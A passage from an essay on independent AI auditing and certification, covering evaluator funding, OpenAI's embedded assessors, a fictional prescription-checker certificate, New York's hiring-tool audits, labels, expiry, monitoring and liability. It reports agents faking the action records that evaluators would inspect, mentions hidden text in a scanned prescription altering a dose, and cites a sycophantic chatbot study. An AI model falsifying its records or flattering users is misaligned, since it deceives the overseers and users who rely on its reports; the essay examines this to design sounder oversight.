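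AI evaluators have so far avoided some of these conflicts by relying on donations. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators because, it says, the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed. CNBC reported that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Siegel-Singh also wants a common pool.

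A pool would weaken the link between an evaluator's verdict and its income, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter would still have a reason not to offend the company. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have admitted to her they are careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

Donations create different loyalties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains that many evaluators share staff, advisers and funders connected with effective altruism. This movement tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, and it has paid for much research on extreme risks from AI. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser of Transluce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators on the same grounds.

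Bak-Coleman has identified a real interest, although he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims and so was unlikely to admire organisations that take them seriously. A donor who fears AI probably won't press an evaluator to pass an unsafe model. The evaluator is more likely to exaggerate a danger, which would be unfair to the developer, or to neglect harms the donor cares less about, such as discrimination. Evaluators from the same small circle may also miss the same problems, so two favourable reports from them may be worth little more than one.

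### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month urging companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and to leave editorial control to the evaluators. This arrangement is similar to having resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. However, those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner can't renegotiate their access.

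OpenAI published its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They fell short of what Altman had promised.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and OpenAI decides which staff they may interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
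| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and the monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run, but with a narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Von Arx said that nobody had access to Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even so, an employee who wants to report something her managers would rather hide is unlikely to ask their permission.

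Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a valuable right that Apollo won in return, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's site, thezvi. Readers should therefore know when information has been withheld, even if they don't learn what it is.

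Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly describes the conditions under which its staff will work. Nobody had offered anything like AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Six weeks is typical of AAL-1. Apollo's four months and access to training records are closer to AAL-2, but an auditor at that level should also be able to interview staff from safety, security, policy and product teams.

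Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when no law required it to choose any, and that counts in the company's favour. These assessments are also pilots, and a company that has never let outsiders into its training systems has some reason to start small. But readers of the eventual reports should check each conclusion against the terms the assessors worked under, because a finding of no subversion is weaker evidence when the assessors could talk only to employees on a list.

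The assessors arrived after a dispute about such conversations. In the week before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company told him only that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

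Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said in their published letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak openly.

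OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, agreed with the letter that monitoring is important, and declined to discuss the details. In an earlier statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the three had mishandled information outside the company's established procedures.

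Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and former employees naturally describe their own conduct in a good light. But the company hasn't said what any of them did wrong, so nobody can check its account. One of the researchers' fears didn't come true, because OpenAI named METR among its assessors five weeks later.

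Fear of speaking openly could do harm even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, so her safest course is to tell the auditor as little as possible. A written rule about what staff may tell an auditor, agreed before the audit and published with the report, would help both sides. An employee could check it before a conversation, and if the company later dismissed her, others could judge whether she had broken it.

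## Wording, updating and withdrawing the certificate

An auditor who gets honest answers from a company's staff still has to tell outsiders what she learned. If she tells them only that the system is "safe", they can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, and they won't know when this is no longer true.

### What a certificate should contain

A certificate for DoseCheck, the fictional prescription checker, could fit on one page. In the specimen below, the claim and trial results come from the earlier example, and the other details are made up.

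| Entry | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| System | DoseCheck version 3.2, with the drug database supplied |
| Claim | During 2027, its suggestions will cause a wrong dose to reach a patient at most once per 100,000 prescriptions, on adult wards where a pharmacist approves every change |
| Criteria | The certifier published this limit on 1 March 2026, before the trials began |
| Evidence | No wrong suggestions on 3,000 old prescriptions; pharmacists caught all 300 planted errors |
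| Assurance level | Limited: three weeks on site, with every trial record but no access to the language model's training |
| Known gaps | Nobody could test whether real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The audit didn't cover children's wards, stolen records or errors that DoseCheck misses |
| Payment | The vendor paid a fixed fee in advance and buys nothing else from the certifier |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |
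| Events that void it | A new version or language model, a connection to any new tool, automatic approval, or nine wrong suggestions in a day at a hospital that checks 2,000 prescriptions |
| Current status | On the certifier's public register, with an address for complaints |

The same audit could have produced a label reading "DoseCheck, certified safe". A manager at a children's hospital would learn from the full certificate that nobody had checked the product for her patients, but the label would probably reassure her. The label also protects the certifier. If DoseCheck harmed five patients per 100,000 prescriptions, anyone could see that the full certificate was wrong, but the issuer of the label could reply that five in 100,000 is quite safe.

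Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically if a key assumption fails. The entries on payment and voiding follow these proposals.

People may ignore a long certificate, as O'Neill's patients ignored their consent forms. In interviews about AI labels, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. A certifier can ease this trade-off by putting the most easily misunderstood limits on the label and linking to the rest. For example, "DoseCheck 3.2: dosing errors, adult wards, until December 2027" is short enough for a box.

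### Verdicts and measurements

A certifier can publish a verdict, a measurement or both. Suppose one product causes a wrong dose once per 110,000 prescriptions and its rival does so once per two million. Both pass a limit of one in 100,000, so a buyer who sees only the verdicts can't tell which is safer. With the measurements, she could choose the safer product or apply a stricter limit. But she would need to know what counts as a good figure, and many people who depend on certificates don't.

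New York City tried publishing measurements without verdicts. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an impact ratio. In one of the city's made-up examples, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.98.

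No ratio counts as a failure, and according to the city's guidance, the law doesn't require any specific action based on the results. In another of the guidance's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. An employer could still post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well break the laws against discrimination.

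Leaving out a pass mark has some merit. In the city's first example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A pass mark of 0.8 would have made the verdict depend on a single applicant, while a reader who sees that there were only 17 can tell that the ratio means little.

Still, a measurement also depends on somebody's choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It adds that an audit may leave out data from some periods if it discloses this.

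### What New York's law revealed

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

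The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, and of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders couldn't check these decisions, so they could infer almost nothing from a missing audit. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and others may behave differently.

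Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a pattern that selective publication can easily produce. Auditors had told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 before the students began. If half of all tools had poor ratios, and employers posted 90% of the good audits and 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the posted audits would be good.

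Employers had a reason not to publish their ratios. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a poor ratio on a company's own website could help somebody win a much larger discrimination case. That risk has probably grown since December 2025, when New York State expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. Local Law 144 had no pass mark, but a published ratio might fail a standard in other laws, and an employer could avoid that test by publishing nothing.

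The city also did little to find missing or faulty audits. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

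Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review couldn't find a company that had published nothing. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on this law and benefit if employers worry about it, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the same gap between the two reviews.

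The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is a weak defence because most complaints might not have reached it. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, but required notices to applicants instead of bias audits.

### How people respond to labels

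If hardly anyone finds or understands a measurement, a simple label looks attractive again. Researchers have tested whether labels increase trust in AI, but less often whether people trust the right systems as a result.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, an early study, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample that matched the Swiss census. Labels increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought that a label could ease worries about personal data, but that worries about how well an AI performs were harder to address. The survey couldn't test whether the added trust was well placed, because participants judged scenarios rather than a real system that could prove reliable or unreliable.

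Other results conflict with this one. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also suggests that labels may raise trust in systems that seem doubtful but add nothing past a "tipping point" where a system seems trustworthy enough. If that is right, labels are most useful to the sellers whom buyers have most reason to doubt, as Edelman suspected of website seals. The study's title also raises the possibility that an assurance might affect how people invest without changing their stated trust, an effect that a survey of trust alone would miss.

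Readers may not care much who issued a label. The people Fischer and colleagues interviewed had mixed preferences between certification by the developer and by a third party, which suggests that a label needs to name its issuer prominently.

The experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) came closer to measuring better-placed trust, although it used warnings instead of certificates. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI system, one that flattered users and agreed with them. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy or about its impact.

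The plain notice had no detectable effect on how people saw the system. The two warnings reduced trust in its moral judgement by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. These are small changes. If trust follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.18 moves the average person from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. The warnings also had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people.

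The system deserved less trust, so the change was in the right direction. But every participant talked to a sycophantic system, and a warning that made people distrust all AI equally would have produced the same result. A better test would give some people a good system and others a bad one, have a fallible certifier label the systems, and count how often people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. If a label increased the use of both systems equally, it would have raised trust without helping people judge which system deserved it.

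### Why certificates go out of date

Even people who read a certificate correctly can be misled by an old one. DoseCheck's certificate could become false in several ways without anybody having lied:

- The vendor replaces the language model, so the trials no longer describe the product.
- A hospital connects DoseCheck to its ordering system, and suggestions take effect before a pharmacist sees them.
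- A children's ward starts using it.
- A criminal discovers that hidden text in a scanned prescription can change the suggested dose.

In the last case, the product is the same one the auditor examined, and only outsiders' knowledge has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

The table compares the main ways of dealing with this.

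| Method | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Needs no one to notice a change | The certificate stays valid if the product changes the day after the audit |
| Reassessment after set events | Responds to new versions, new uses and reported attacks | The vendor may not report the event, or may call an update minor |
| Continuous monitoring | Can catch changes that nobody announced | Detects rare failures late, and relies on the records being honest |

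In New York, a bias audit expires after a year. If a certificate instead requires reassessment after certain events, the certifier should define those events by facts that others can check, such as a new version number, because "any significant change" lets the vendor decide what is significant. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated checks of things that change quickly.

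Monitoring can be much faster than an annual audit. DoseCheck's safety case allowed one wrong suggestion per 1,000 prescriptions, or about two a day at a hospital that checks 2,000. Suppose an unannounced update made wrong suggestions ten times as common. Pharmacists would then see about 20 a day, and a rule that suspends DoseCheck after nine would have a 99.8% chance of acting on the first day. Without any change in the product, the same rule would cause a false alarm about once in 12 years. (Both figures assume that the errors are independent and that pharmacists report them.)

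If pharmacists miss one wrong suggestion in 100, the hospital has less than a one-in-five chance of giving a patient a wrong dose on that first day. An annual audit would find the fault after six months on average, by which time about 36 patients would have received a wrong dose.

### Whether monitoring can replace certification

Depp, who argues that no finite test can certify an AI system, wants continuous assurance instead of a checkpoint before release. He compares AI with drug manufacturing, where American regulators expect companies to keep verifying their production process after sales begin, because tests on samples of the finished drug can't catch every variation. He thinks people learn about safety largely through use. A hospital, for example, may combine a model with data and tools that nobody in a laboratory thought of.

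Depp's comparison also shows why monitoring needs criteria. He explains that drug companies must meet predetermined standards for strength, quality and purity. A factory could measure purity every second, but without a standard it would never have a reason to stop production. Similarly, a vendor that monitors DoseCheck but hasn't set a limit can attribute 20 wrong suggestions to a busy day.

Other supporters of continuous assessment include criteria in their proposals. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) propose "dynamic certification", in which an overseer approves a system for a narrow use and widens the permission as evidence accumulates. A drone might start with daytime flights over farmland and later gain permission to fly at night or over towns. If its performance got worse or a new risk appeared, the overseer could restrict or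 revoke the permission. Bakirtzis and colleagues say this requires verifiable safety criteria and clear thresholds for each step. Dynamic certification also requires an initial decision that the drone is safe enough to fly at all, which can't come from monitoring because there is nothing to monitor yet.

Depp is right that using a system reveals dangers that no one wrote a criterion for. A certifier can add criteria as new kinds of failure appear, if it dates each change and applies the new criteria to everyone.

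Monitoring is also weak if the system can tamper with the evidence. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the record that evaluators would inspect. According to Depp, outside investigators found successfully faked records of the agents' actions in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A monitor therefore needs some records that the system can't write to. For DoseCheck, the pharmacists' own reports would be enough.

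### Withdrawing a certificate

Withdrawing a certificate protects people only if they hear about it. A vendor can leave an old label on its website for years, so the label should link to a register that shows whether the certificate is still valid. The register should keep withdrawn certificates listed, with the reasons for withdrawal, because a buyer can learn more about a certifier from its admitted mistakes than from a list of current clients. Hospitals also need a plan for working without DoseCheck, or they may keep using it after the certificate lapses.

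Certifiers may be reluctant to withdraw a certificate because they can lose a paying client and withdrawal may look like an admission that the audit was poor. TRUSTe, for example, hardly ever revoked a seal. This is less of a problem if certain events automatically void a certificate, since the certifier then has to justify keeping it in force rather than withdrawing it.

### Making the certifier pay for mistakes

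Legal liability gives a certifier a financial reason to get its verdicts right. Suppose a certifier wrongly passes four unsafe systems, and extra tests costing $2 million would cut that to one. If each unsafe system that passes causes $1 million of harm, the tests would prevent $3 million of it. A certifier that had to pay for all the harm would save $1 million overall by running the tests, while one that never pays for its mistakes would lose $2 million.

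If victims could prove their claims only half the time, though, the tests would save the certifier just $1.5 million, and it would be cheaper to skip them. Liability therefore works better when the certificate makes a precise claim. A patient's lawyer could show from hospital records that DoseCheck had exceeded one error in 100,000, but it would be much harder to prove that it wasn't "safe".

Courts have sometimes let people who relied on a certifier sue it. In 1969, a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in shoes with the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher. The publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes, but it had told readers that it made sure such products were good. New York's highest court, worried about unlimited claims, held in 1931 that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's balance sheet weren't liable for negligence to a lender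 who had relied on it, although they could be liable for fraud. The lawsuits against TÜV over PIP's breast implants show how long such disputes can last and how differently courts can judge the same conduct.

A certificate can also protect the developer from legal claims. Depp cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which held that federal approval of a medical device barred patients' claims under state law against its approved design and labelling. If an AI certificate had that effect, a carelessly issued one would harm patients and also take away their legal remedy. Depp opposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI developers, but he thinks that passing a federal evaluation shouldn't automatically defeat a valid claim.

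Liability also has drawbacks. Depp describes a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products in years when they faced product-liability lawsuits, though the lawsuits also led companies to develop safer devices. Certifiers facing lawsuits would probably reject safe systems more often.

Lawsuits give a certifier too little reason to guard against the worst disasters. A certifier with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster as a $20 million one. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer checked the certifier's work before setting a price. A regulator could also act before any disaster by withdrawing a certifier's accreditation when back-checks showed too many false passes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors whose work falls short.

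A certifier that fears lawsuits may hide its errors. Lawmakers could reduce its liability if it promptly withdraws a faulty certificate and tells every known user why, and increase its liability for each day it delays after learning of the fault. The certifier would then save money by reporting its error before anyone else does.
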